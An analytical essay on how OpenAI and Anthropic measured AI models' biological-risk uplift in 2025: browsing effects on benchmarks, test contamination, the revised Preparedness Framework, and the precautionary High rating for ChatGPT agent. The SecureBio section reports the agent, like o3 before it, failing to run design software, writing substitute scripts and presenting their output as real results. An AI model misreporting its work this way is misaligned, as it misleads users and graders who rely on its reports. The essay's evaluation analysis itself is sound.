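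Anthropic had run trials in which people attempted weapons-related tasks with and without the model, while OpenAI's biology tests for deep research included no such comparison. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary on LessWrong, reports an uplift of about 2.1 times in Anthropic's bioweapons evaluation. Such trials are closer than question sets to what both thresholds describe, although a written task cannot show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

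The companies also warned of different things. Anthropic's warning concerned its next model and the protections it might need, which its policy allowed it to apply once it could no longer rule the danger out. It applied them three months later to Claude Opus 4 and described the decision as precautionary. OpenAI's warning concerned what its existing models could nearly do for a novice. It was among the first statements in which a developer placed its own existing models just below a novice threshold it had defined in advance, but it was not the first public warning by a developer that such a threshold was close.

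## What web access added to the test scores

OpenAI ran its biology tests on deep research with and without web access. In April 2025 it did the same in some tests of o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that use browsing as one of several tools. These paired runs are the most direct evidence of what the web added, because only the model's access changes between them. In every biology comparison for which OpenAI stated a difference, browsing added between zero and seven percentage points.

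### The published comparisons

The table combines the results OpenAI reported for deep research with those in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). Many scores, especially for o3 and o4-mini, appear only as bars in charts, so the table includes just the numbers and comparisons that OpenAI stated in the text.

| Test | Model and version | Without browsing | With browsing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
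| Long-form biorisk questions | Deep research, pre-mitigation | Above 20% in every category | Not stated | No pair |
| Virology troubleshooting | Deep research, pre-mitigation | Not stated | 62% | No pair, though OpenAI wrote that browsing helped |
| Virology troubleshooting | Deep research, released | Not stated | 55% | No pair |
| BioLP-Bench | Deep research, released | Not stated | Not stated | 2 points |
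| ProtocolQA | Deep research, released | 27% | 28% | 1 point |
| Tacit knowledge | Deep research, version not stated | Probably 68% | Probably 72% | 4 points |
| WMDP Biology | Deep research, released | 87% | 90% | 3 points |
| ProtocolQA | o3, helpful-only | Not stated | 43%, later lowered | No pair |
| Tacit knowledge | o3, launch candidate | Not stated | Not stated | 7 points |
| Tacit knowledge | o4-mini, launch candidate | Not stated | Not stated | None |

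Deep research almost certainly scored 72% on the tacit knowledge set with browsing and 68% without it. OpenAI lists the scores "with and without browsing" as "68% and 72%", which in that order would mean that browsing lowered the score, but it then reports a 4% uplift from browsing. The 87% for WMDP without browsing is also an inference, from a score of 90% with browsing and a stated gain of three points.

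OpenAI said that browsing improved performance on the virology questions because the model found useful information online. SecureBio had not published the questions, so the model could not have found their answers. This is OpenAI's clearest statement that retrieval helps with laboratory troubleshooting, but the text does not include a score without browsing, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was. The 62% and 55% scores both come from runs with browsing, but from versions with different safety training. The seven-point difference between them equals the largest browsing effect in the table.

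Pre-mitigation deep research could supply part of the answer at every stage from memory, even on the long-form questions, where one might expect a research agent to gain most from the web. It scored above 20% in every category without browsing.

The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini also scored above 20% in every long-form category. On the virology questions, all the o3 and o4-mini models beat the human average of 40%. On the tacit knowledge set, they scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but no higher than the experts' consensus (80%). OpenAI judged that neither model reached its High threshold. It repeated its "on the cusp" warning and added that help for experts, though a limited risk in itself, might be an early sign of what was to come.

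On BioLP-Bench, the two best performers were the pre-mitigation version of deep research without browsing and the released version with browsing. Browsing therefore did not improve the pre-mitigation version's score, and may have lowered it. The test set-up might explain this. In its cybersecurity and software tests, OpenAI adjusted the pre-mitigation version's settings and tools to improve results in the runs without browsing, but not in the runs with it. If it did the same in biology, the comparison would understate what browsing adds to that version. The comparison could also overstate the benefit, because OpenAI trained deep research to search, and a model that loses a tool it relies on may do worse than one trained to work from memory.

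### Which differences exceed the noise

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question. The standard error of a score is the typical amount it would vary if the tester drew a new set of similar questions. For a score of 28%, it is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 108) = 0.043, or about four points, so a one-point gain is almost no evidence of improvement.

This calculation treats a single score in isolation, but the model answered the same questions with and without browsing. Some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out, and the uncertainty in the difference depends on how many answers changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that browsing corrected ten wrong answers and spoiled nine right ones. The net gain would be one question, with a standard error of about √19 / 108, or four points again. If browsing had corrected one answer and spoiled none, the standard error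 would fall to about one point, but a single changed answer could still easily be luck. OpenAI did not publish how many answers changed in each direction.

On WMDP's 1,520 biology questions, three points is about 46 questions. The standard error is a little under one point for each score and about 1.2 points for the difference, even if we ignore that both scores come from the same questions. The gain is two and a half times as large as that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it has the strongest statistical support of the gains reported here. But it is also one of the most exposed to contamination, because WMDP is a public test and the model may have found discussion of its questions online.

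The two-point difference on BioLP-Bench amounts to 16 of its 800 questions. If the scores, both near 40%, came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points. The questions also come from only 11 protocols, which increases the uncertainty because a model that misunderstands one protocol may miss many of its questions. OpenAI did not state the number of tacit knowledge questions. If the scores of 68% and 72% came from independent samples, each sample would need about a thousand questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Comparing answers to the same questions could reduce that number considerably, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

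OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals do not settle the matter, because its bootstrap method resamples the model's attempts but keeps the set of questions fixed. If a model always solved 30 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions and always failed the rest, every resample would give 27.8% and the interval would have no width, even though a fresh set of 108 questions could easily produce 24% or 32%. OpenAI warned that its intervals can be too narrow when a question's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and the attempts are few.

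A narrow interval means that the model would probably get a similar score if it took the same test again, but browsing could still add more or less on other laboratory problems. The intervals also don't account for systematic errors by the grader or any effect of the prompts and settings, which may suit one mode better than the other.

### How browsing contaminates a test

Because an agent can look up answers during a test, OpenAI concluded that it needed tests whose solutions are not on the public internet. The virology and tacit knowledge sets qualified because they were unpublished. OpenAI considered WMDP and BioLP-Bench contaminated because both are public, and it saw some remaining risk of contamination in ProtocolQA, which it had adapted from a public set.

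An answer key clearly counts as contamination, but a page that explains the relevant biology does not, because research agents are meant to find such pages. Forum posts with hints, partial solutions, and the article from which someone wrote the question fall in between and can be hard to classify.

Researchers have developed several ways to detect the problem. The simplest is to compare the text an agent retrieved with the reference solution. *Agent2World* (2025), a study of agents that write simulation programs, flagged a task if the two shared ten consecutive words, and found no such case in 50 tasks. This check misses answers that are worded differently.

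Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separated three degrees of exposure. In the mildest, the search results include web addresses that point to the test itself, which they detected by matching address patterns. In a more serious form, a page contains the wording of the question but not its answer, which they measured by the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question. In the worst form, a page contains both question and answer, which they detected by having another language model read the page. Compared with human labels on one test, the model identified 83% of the exposed answers with no false positives.

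They applied these methods to public medical tests, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches and intermediate answers they could inspect. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, they recorded 39 steps where the agent came across an exposed answer. Its provisional answer was correct 8% of the time at that step and 90% one step later. A suspicious web address alone had no consistent effect, so a filter that discards every run containing one would remove many valid runs.

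Wang and colleagues reported that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This matches a gap in their results on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address appeared. However, the agent encountered exposed answers on only three questions, which can account for at most two points of the gap. The rest may have arisen because the questions with suspicious addresses were easier, or because the agent also found useful pages alongside the suspicious ones.

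In their test of Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions, the system opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, because it could already answer nearly all the questions. A small effect from browsing therefore doesn't rule out extensive contamination.

OpenAI inferred from the small score differences on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA that browsing had not contaminated those results much. This is a reasonable inference about the net effect on scores. The small differences are weaker evidence about how the agent reached its answers, since leaked solutions could have raised some scores while misleading pages lowered others.

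### The cybersecurity analysis

OpenAI examined contamination much more closely in its cybersecurity tests of deep research. The tests used more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string of text. People who solve these challenges often publish their solutions.

The first two columns of figures below show the share of challenges that the released agent solved at least once in 12 attempts. The last two show its average success rate on a single attempt, before and after OpenAI removed the runs in which the agent found hints or solutions online.

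| Level | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing, all runs | One attempt, browsing, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

On collegiate challenges, browsing seemed to add 36 points. When OpenAI inspected the runs, it found many in which the agent had read crucial steps, or the hidden string itself, in a published solution. Once it removed those runs, the collegiate success rate on a single attempt fell from 56.8% to 39%. The remaining difference between the agents with and without browsing was within the margin of error at every level. OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from contamination and that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking ability.

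The figures also give a rough idea of how often the agent found help. Let *x* be the share of collegiate runs that OpenAI removed, and assume that all of them succeeded. Then *x* + (1 − *x*) × 0.39 = 0.568, which gives *x* = 0.29. If some of them failed, the share must have been higher. So, if OpenAI's rates are simple averages over runs, at least 29% of collegiate runs were contaminated.

Repeated attempts magnify the problem. If each attempt had a 29% chance of finding a published solution, the chance that at least one in 12 would find one is 1 − 0.71¹², or 98%. In practice the chance varies, since some challenges have more published solutions than others. But the calculation shows how a leak in under a third of runs can produce a 91% success rate when only one attempt has to succeed.

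Removing contaminated runs does not fully recreate a clean test. An agent may be more likely to look for a solution online when it is stuck. If so, the remaining runs contain more of the easy successes, and the corrected score is still too high. But some of the removed runs might have succeeded without help. OpenAI therefore had good reason to switch to results without browsing for challenges of this kind, as it did in its system cards for o3 and o4-mini and for ChatGPT agent.

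### Biology had no equivalent check

OpenAI published no before-and-after analysis of this kind for biology in the system cards for deep research, o3 and o4-mini, or ChatGPT agent, the successor product of July 2025. Such an analysis was less necessary for the virology and tacit knowledge questions, because their answers were not online. Browsing also raised scores on the public tests far less than it did in cybersecurity, which limits how much contamination could have inflated them. However, later ProtocolQA results show that a small difference in one model does not reliably predict a small difference in the next.

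In April 2025, the helpful-only version of o3 with browsing was the only OpenAI model to beat the median scientist on ProtocolQA, scoring 43% against 42%. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a lower score for the same model, which it attributed to "further decontamination efforts". The text doesn't give the new score or the decontamination method, but it places every model in the new comparison, including o3, below the median scientist.

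o3 originally led the scientists by one question out of 108, which was never good evidence that it had overtaken them. The correction did not change o3's rating, since OpenAI had already placed the model below High, but it did change the ranking of the models. ChatGPT agent had the highest score in July, at below 42%. If o3 had kept its 43%, the new agent would have appeared to do worse than its predecessor on this test.

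The correction suggests that some of o3's success depended on material it should not have had. In February, OpenAI had concluded from deep research's one-point difference on the same questions that contamination had little impact. Both conclusions may be right, because the two models may have searched differently. If so, a developer needs to repeat the contamination check for each new agent, even on a test where contamination barely affected an earlier agent's score.

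The correction is also easy to miss for someone who reads only the o3 and o4-mini card. OpenAI added new material to the card's web edition in April 2026 but didn't change the sentence stating that o3 beat the median scientist on ProtocolQA.

### Two explanations for the small differences

One explanation is that retrieval adds little because the models already contain most of the information they would find. Without the web, deep research answered 87% of the WMDP questions correctly and earned marks in every category of the long-form test. Browsing also made no clear difference to the cybersecurity results once OpenAI had removed the leaked solutions. In two other tests outside biology, deep research scored the same with or without browsing, solving 68% of a set of real software problems and winning medals in 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions. If this explanation is correct,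 most of the danger comes from the model itself, and switching off the browser would remove very little of it. That would be consistent with OpenAI's decision to warn about its models in general when it released deep research.

The other explanation is that the tests could not have shown a large benefit. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific chose tacit knowledge questions with obscure answers, and a search engine can't retrieve answers that nobody has written down. On WMDP, a model that already scores 87% can gain at most 13 points. Browsing added three points, which removed almost a quarter of the model's remaining errors.

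There is good evidence that browsing helps a great deal when the missing information is a written fact. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o3 answered 49% correctly without the web, and OpenAI reported 95% with browsing in the ChatGPT agent card. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3's score rose from 59% to 97%. SimpleQA is public, so some of the gain on it may come from leaked answers, but the model evidently didn't struggle with the biology tests because it couldn't use a search engine.

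Medical questions provide a closer comparison. On MedXpertQA, a hard set of 2,450 specialist examination questions, Wang and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch scored 28% without search and 41% with it. The agent came across a leaked answer on only 23 questions, so leaks could explain at most one of the 12 points gained. Tongyi is built on a fairly small model, so it probably had more facts to look up than deep research did. The result still shows that search can help substantially with expert questions when the knowledge is written down.

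The small gain on ProtocolQA is the hardest to blame on the test. As Ho and Berg had pointed out, an attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol. Deep research could try to do the same, but browsing raised its score at diagnosing failed experiments by only one point. The agent may have failed to find the right protocol, or found several versions and been unable to tell which difference had caused the failure. OpenAI did not publish an analysis of the runs that would distinguish between these.

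Newer models may benefit more from web access. On Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2*, a later test of protocol troubleshooting, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.6% in its basic configuration and 61.6% with tools in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 53.6% to 58.4%. But the runs with tools are also labeled "high", which probably refers to greater reasoning effort, and the tools may include more than a browser. The gains are an upper limit on what browsing contributed only if the other changes did not lower the scores.

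Neither explanation fits well with the seven points that o3 gained on the tacit knowledge set. This was the largest reported effect of browsing, and it came on questions whose answers were supposed to be hard to find. The gain may be due to chance, especially as o4-mini gained nothing. Alternatively, since the questions were multiple choice, o3 may have used related pages to rule out wrong options, which can help even when no page contains the answer.

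Both explanations probably hold, but for different tests. Prior knowledge explains the WMDP result well, and question design explains much of the tacit knowledge result. Either way, browsing added little to the scores behind the "on the cusp" warning, except possibly on the virology questions. Browsing could still help a person using the agent, because test scores don't measure the days of reading an agent might save or the value of links that lead a user to an obscure paper.

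A better test would compare the same model with and without web access, using unpublished questions whose answers are spread across a few scientific papers. SecureBio ran a similar test on ChatGPT agent in July 2025, using ten questions that depended on literature search, but it compared the agent with o3 instead of with the same agent offline.

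## ChatGPT agent and the decision to assume High capability in July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with the ability to operate websites and run programs. The company treated the agent as having High capability in biology, meaning that it could help novices create known biological threats, and applied the safeguards its rules require at that level, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the definition. Five months earlier, OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of this capability. By the launch, the company had also rewritten the definition, rated o3 below it, and predicted that o3's successors would reach it.

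### A narrower definition of High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version of December 2023 on 15 April. The main changes for biology were these:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Category | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together | Biological and chemical threats only |
| Helps experts create a known threat | Medium | No level |
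| Helps people with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
| Enables an expert to develop a novel threat | High, or Critical if highly dangerous | Critical if highly dangerous, otherwise no level |
| Standard of comparison | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | Tools available in 2021 |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is Medium or below | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

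Before April, a model could reach High by helping an expert develop a novel threat. The new High level depends only on whether a model helps novices with known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so a novice in this sense is closer to a science student than to a layperson.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI had dropped the two lower levels. OpenAI explained that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, but dropping them made the ratings less informative. In February, readers could tell from deep research's Medium rating that it could help experts. Under the new rules, a model that greatly helped experts and one that helped nobody would both be below High, and readers would have to look for the difference in the accompanying text.

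The new definition also sets a fixed baseline. It requires "counterfactual assistance", meaning help that a person would not get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so the help people now get from chatbots and AI-written search results does not raise the baseline for later models. Without a fixed year, a developer could compare each model with its predecessor and find only a small improvement every time. Measured against 2021, small improvements can add up until a model crosses the threshold, which became central to OpenAI's argument in July. The baseline is hard to test against, however, because nobody can give a control group the web of 2021. A trial that lets the control group use today's search engines, with their built-in AI answers, would tend to understate uplift as the framework defines it.

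As before, OpenAI treats certain test scores as warning signs and leaves the judgement to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership. OpenAI sets these scores, which it calls "indicative thresholds", in advance and can follow up with slower "deep dives", such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The framework gives no threshold scores for biology. The forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

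OpenAI lists three possible outcomes of this review: the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for deeper research. The company also commits to starting work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal determination. The July decision went further than this commitment requires, because OpenAI applied the High safeguards to a public release without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold.

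An agent may need a new assessment under these rules even if its underlying model is old. The rules cover any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, and any existing model to which OpenAI adds significant new features. OpenAI also wrote that its biology tests examine whether a model can work directly with outside tools, for example by ordering materials online. OpenAI therefore treated web access as part of what a model can do, as well as a way to look up answers.

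OpenAI also changed the condition for releasing a High model. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the risk of severe harm, and its leadership makes the final decision. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### Why o3 stayed below the threshold

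OpenAI first applied the new rules on 16 April, when it released o3 and o4-mini. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached High in any category, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, which describes how a High model could cause harm and how well the company's protections work. OpenAI still added safeguards in the sensitive areas.

Outsiders could not check this rating any better than they could the February warning. OpenAI published strong laboratory-test scores for o3, one of which it later corrected, but did not explain what the model still lacked. The American and British government AI safety institutes had early access to test both models' biological capabilities, but the outside findings OpenAI summarised in its section on third-party assessments concerned autonomy, deception and cybersecurity.

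### The forecast of June 2025

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a post of 18 June, went beyond the earlier warning and said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High, although o3 was still below it. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told Axios he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level.

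In the same post, OpenAI said it would act before it had proof because it did not think it acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It acknowledged that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might make a biological weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. It considered access to laboratories and materials still a barrier, but not an absolute one. It was investing in laboratory studies to measure how well novices perform harmless substitute tasks, and was building safeguards before the results came in.

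OpenAI had already added early versions of these safeguards to o3 and other models below High, and had used that experience to improve its monitoring and human review. The safeguards on o3 and ChatGPT agent therefore differed less than their ratings suggest. The post also shows that OpenAI had settled much of its July position in advance. It had predicted the rating, said it would not wait for certainty, and started on the safeguards a month before it published any results for the new agent.

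### The launch of ChatGPT agent

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the product uses its own computer to work through websites, run code, and produce slideshows and spreadsheets. It combines the multi-step research of deep research with the ability to click and type in a browser, which came from Operator, an earlier product. It also has a terminal with limited network access, and it can read files from services such as Google Drive if the user connects them. Its underlying model is in the same family as o3.

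OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability". *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) described the agent as the first product the company had classified this way for biological risk. Two OpenAI researchers, Keren Gu and Boaz Barak, publicly defended the decision. Gu repeated that the evidence was not definitive. Barak wrote that he could not say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

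Some press coverage made the decision look like a finding. Nolan's article says the High classification means that the model can meaningfully assist novices. That is how the level is defined, but OpenAI had not concluded that the agent could do this. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) also omits the uncertainty, though the article says that the model "might" raise the risk.

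OpenAI described the threshold in two different ways. Under its framework, the threshold is whether a model enables novices to "create known biological or chemical threats". In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI described it as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". This is a more demanding test, because a person could make a known biological agent and still fail to harm anyone with it. A lack of definitive evidence for severe harm therefore leaves open how strong the evidence was that the model could help novices create known threats.

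### The argument for assuming High

OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already on the cusp of High, that the agent was an incremental improvement on them, and that a series of minor improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This argument also depends on OpenAI's assumptions, stated in June, that its tests cannot show exactly when a model crosses it and that waiting for proof could be disastrous.

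The rest of the argument depends on the claim that earlier models were close to High capability. This claim has the same weakness as the February warning, because the tests behind it did not measure what a novice could do. But the argument still holds if the claim is somewhat uncertain, because it requires only a realistic chance that the earlier models were close.

OpenAI's own tests support the claim that the latest gain was small. The agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% in every category of the long-form questions. The agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the highest score on ProtocolQA but remained below the median scientist. On tacit knowledge, every model scored between the 80th-percentile expert and the expert consensus, and OpenAI reported "some uplift from browsing" but gave no figure in the text. OpenAI's list of main biology tests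 no longer included WMDP or BioLP-Bench, the two public tests it had considered contaminated in February.

Small gains add up if they are real and the baseline stays fixed, but each one can be too small to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ProtocolQA scores are around 35% and each of five successive models truly improves by three percentage points. If the scores came from independent sets of 108 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 108), or about 6.5 points. Each gain would be less than half the standard error and would look like noise, while the total gain of 15 points would be 2.3 times the standard error and would probably stand out. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could therefore miss a substantial change.

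The same arithmetic can also overstate progress. Five differences that are all noise do not add up to progress, and a gain in one skill does not make up for another that a novice still lacks. If the remaining obstacle is laboratory work, models may improve for years at answering questions about published literature without removing it. So the premise holds only for gains in whatever is holding novices back.

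It is hard to tell when a model crosses the High threshold because the threshold describes the success of people who attempt something dangerous and illegal, which no ethical experiment can test directly. OpenAI has to infer it from question sets, harmless substitute tasks and expert opinion, each of which covers only part of the process. Better studies could narrow the uncertainty, but the laboratory trials that OpenAI mentioned in June take much longer than the three months between o3 and ChatGPT agent.

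Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the High capability threshold, *L* the expected harm that the High safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the burden of those safeguards, including wrongly refused requests from legitimate biologists. Precaution is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C/L*. In an invented example where the harm prevented is 50 times the burden, any probability above 2% would be enough. OpenAI published no such estimate, but this reasoning explains how it could coherently apply the safeguards without definitive evidence. Definitive evidence would put *p* close to 1, and a threat on the scale of thousands of deaths justifies action at a much lower probability.

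Barak added a reason to expect *L* to be larger for biology than for nuclear weapons. Nolan quotes him as arguing that materials are less of a barrier to biological threats, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. A model that makes this knowledge less scarce weakens the first of these protections.

Anthropic's policy had explicitly allowed its precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI's framework lists no such outcome, but the company reached the same result through a judgement about accumulated progress. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, welcomed OpenAI's decision as a "thoughtful, proactive approach". She is a consultant to NTI | bio, the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

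### Was there an improvement to react to?

Even with browsing and without refusals, the agent scored no higher than its predecessors in virology. This is an obvious problem for OpenAI's account, because one would expect a higher score if the decision rests on an improvement over models that OpenAI had rated below High.

One reply is that this test had little bearing on whether a model had recently crossed a threshold, because every model, even the much older GPT-4o, already scored above the human average. The questions also supply the relevant details and possible answers, so a research agent has little chance to use its main strength. On this view, the flat score is weak evidence against the decision, but OpenAI's familiar tests also provided almost none of the evidence for an improvement. Apart from the lead on ProtocolQA, that evidence came mainly from outside specialists who used the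 agent.

Another objection is that the argument would apply to any later model. If no test can show that a model is below the threshold, and its predecessor already warranted precaution, then any successor at least as capable must too. This pattern soon continued with OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would treat gpt-5-thinking as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

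Such a ratchet is reasonable if capabilities keep rising, since it would be strange to relax precautions for a stronger model. It is also less automatic than the objection suggests, because a smaller or weaker model could still be rated below High. But the objection is right that the rating becomes less informative. Once OpenAI assumes High for every leading model, readers can't learn from the rating whether a model is slightly or greatly more dangerous than the last. The company would need evidence that could raise or lower its assessment, such as a trial of whether novices with an unrestricted model do better than a control group. In July, OpenAI did give novices a quiz with and without the agent, but the agent's safeguards were on, so the result cannot establish what the underlying model could do.

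If a modest chance of having crossed the threshold was enough in July, then o3, which OpenAI described in April as on the cusp, would seem to call for the same treatment. By the inequality above, treating the two models differently makes sense only if *p* or *L* rose appreciably between the two releases, or if *C* fell. *C* may well have fallen, because OpenAI had spent the intervening months building and testing safeguards. But OpenAI did not give this as a reason. It pointed to an increase in capability, for which SecureBio provided the most specific evidence.

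### SecureBio's assessment

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of the agent through the ChatGPT platform. According to the summary in OpenAI's system card, they found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that gain little from finding and analysing several sources, and more capable on tasks that benefit from doing so. They thought this advantage gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

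| Part of the assessment | Material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 hard and 10 control questions | Solved the controls and failed the hard questions, like o3 |
| Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests | 5 hard and 5 control questions from each | Scored below o3 after its behaviour changed |
| World-Class Biology | 10 literature-search questions | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
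| Design task | Writing code for a standard problem in molecular biology | Perfect score in nearly every run |
| Acquisition task | Computer-based test of obtaining a pathogen | Partial success |
| Design software | One task from an unfinished test | Failed to run the software and misreported the results |
| Manual probing | About 10 hours with two virologists | Better citations and more complex requests |

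SecureBio deliberately built the question sets from hard questions and easy controls. o3 had answered each hard question correctly in at most 3 of 10 runs. o3 and other leading models always got most of the control questions right, although five of the virology controls were easy only for o3. For every question, at least one human expert had answered correctly, so none was impossible. This design cannot measure an overall score, but it can show whether the agent solves problems that o3 usually got wrong.

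The agent failed the 15 hard virology questions even though it could search the web. This agrees with the flat result on OpenAI's version of the test and suggests that the missing knowledge was hard to retrieve or that the agent could not apply what it found.

World-Class Biology gave the opposite result. Highly experienced biologists had written this test from their own work to measure what SecureBio later described as "very rare expert-level knowledge". For the agent, the testers picked ten questions that depend mainly on a comprehensive literature search and that o3 usually answered incorrectly. The information needed might appear in a single publication or be spread across several. The agent solved four, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

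An average of 1.5 correct answers out of ten is a success rate of 15% per question. If the agent had the same rate on every question, its chance of solving at least four would be one minus the chance of solving none, one, two or three:

1 − (0.197 + 0.347 + 0.276 + 0.130) = 0.05

So an agent no better than o3 would do this well about one time in 20. If some questions were easier than others but the average rate was still 15%, the chance would be somewhat lower. With five questions at 30% and five at zero, for instance, it would be 3%.

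The way SecureBio selected the questions makes the result less impressive than this figure suggests. If the testers used the same ten runs to choose the questions and to calculate the average, they would tend to pick questions on which o3 had been unlucky, and its true success rate would be higher than 15%. If that rate were 20%, the chance of four or more correct answers would rise to 12%.

A selected set of questions can also make two equally good models look unequal. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each solve 40% of a large pool of questions and that their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions that the first model fails, the second will still solve about 40% of them and will look far better. The four correct answers might therefore reflect a difference in which questions the models fail rather than an overall advantage.

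The virology questions provide a partial check on this explanation, because SecureBio also selected the hard ones by o3's failures. If selection alone had produced the agent's success, the agent should have solved some of these too. Across the two sets, it apparently solved four of the 25 questions selected this way, all among the ten that required a literature search. If every question had been equally likely to be solved, the chance that all four would be among those ten is (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (25 × 24 × 23 × 22), or 1.7%. The two sets also differ in subject and format, so this result does not isolate the effect of retrieval, but it makes SecureBio's interpretation more plausible than the comparison with o3 alone does.

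### Failures during SecureBio's tests

The agent's behaviour seemed to change while SecureBio was using its two other question sets, which cover practical work with human pathogens and general molecular biology. The agent had previously worked through long chains of web searches, reasoning and code. Now it often answered after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. The results on these 20 questions are therefore little evidence of how the agent performs as OpenAI designed it.

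The episode offers an accidental comparison, because the agent appeared to lose its advantage when it stopped working at length. One would expect this if the advantage came from research, but the agent stopped both searching and reasoning at length, so either change could explain the drop. The episode also shows a practical weakness in outside testing, since an evaluator who uses a live service may be unable to keep the system the same from one day to the next.

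The agent's performance was uneven on tasks that required it to act. It did very well when it could write a program to solve a standard design problem. It only partly succeeded on the acquisition task, though it got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models. When SecureBio asked it to use a specialised design program, it could not install or run the software. It instead wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

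A specialist might notice that the results were implausible or ask for the program's log files, but a novice would probably accept the results and spend time and money on a worthless design. This reduces the uplift a novice could expect, but it also complicates the assessment, because a grader who reads only the final report could credit the agent with work it never did.

### The expert sessions

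Separately, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each. They tried potentially dangerous tasks, then completed a survey about the agent's performance, its value to users of different skill levels, and how it compared with other models and resources. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

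Evaluators judged ChatGPT agent close to a subject-matter expert on tasks that mainly required information, such as retrieving procedures and troubleshooting. It did worse on agentic tasks, where it had to operate software or carry out steps online. OpenAI attributed this partly to incomplete responses and technical glitches. These problems don't offer lasting protection, because a developer would want to fix them for ordinary customers. In July 2025, however, they meant that the new ability to act on the web contributed less than the older ability to find and explain information.

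The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement. The agent could cut days of research to minutes. Less experienced people, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills and the ability to judge the answers. The agent also gave incorrect details that could set even a semi-experienced person back months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who persisted through such setbacks.

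These judgements fit OpenAI's statement that the evidence was not definitive. The people the experts expected to benefit most had more experience than novices as the framework defines them, while the undergraduate fits that definition closely. Persistence matters because an error that wastes several months may end one person's attempt and only delay another's. A few hours of expert testing cannot show which is more common. The sessions involved seven people, had no control group and used a scale based on personal impressions, so they are better evidence of what the agent could supply than of what a novice would achieve.

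OpenAI's threat model reflects the same concern about skilled users. Besides the novice threshold, it includes a second route, in which a model helps experts create, modify and deploy known threats. The April revision had removed the level that covered such help, but by July OpenAI had decided to guard against it.

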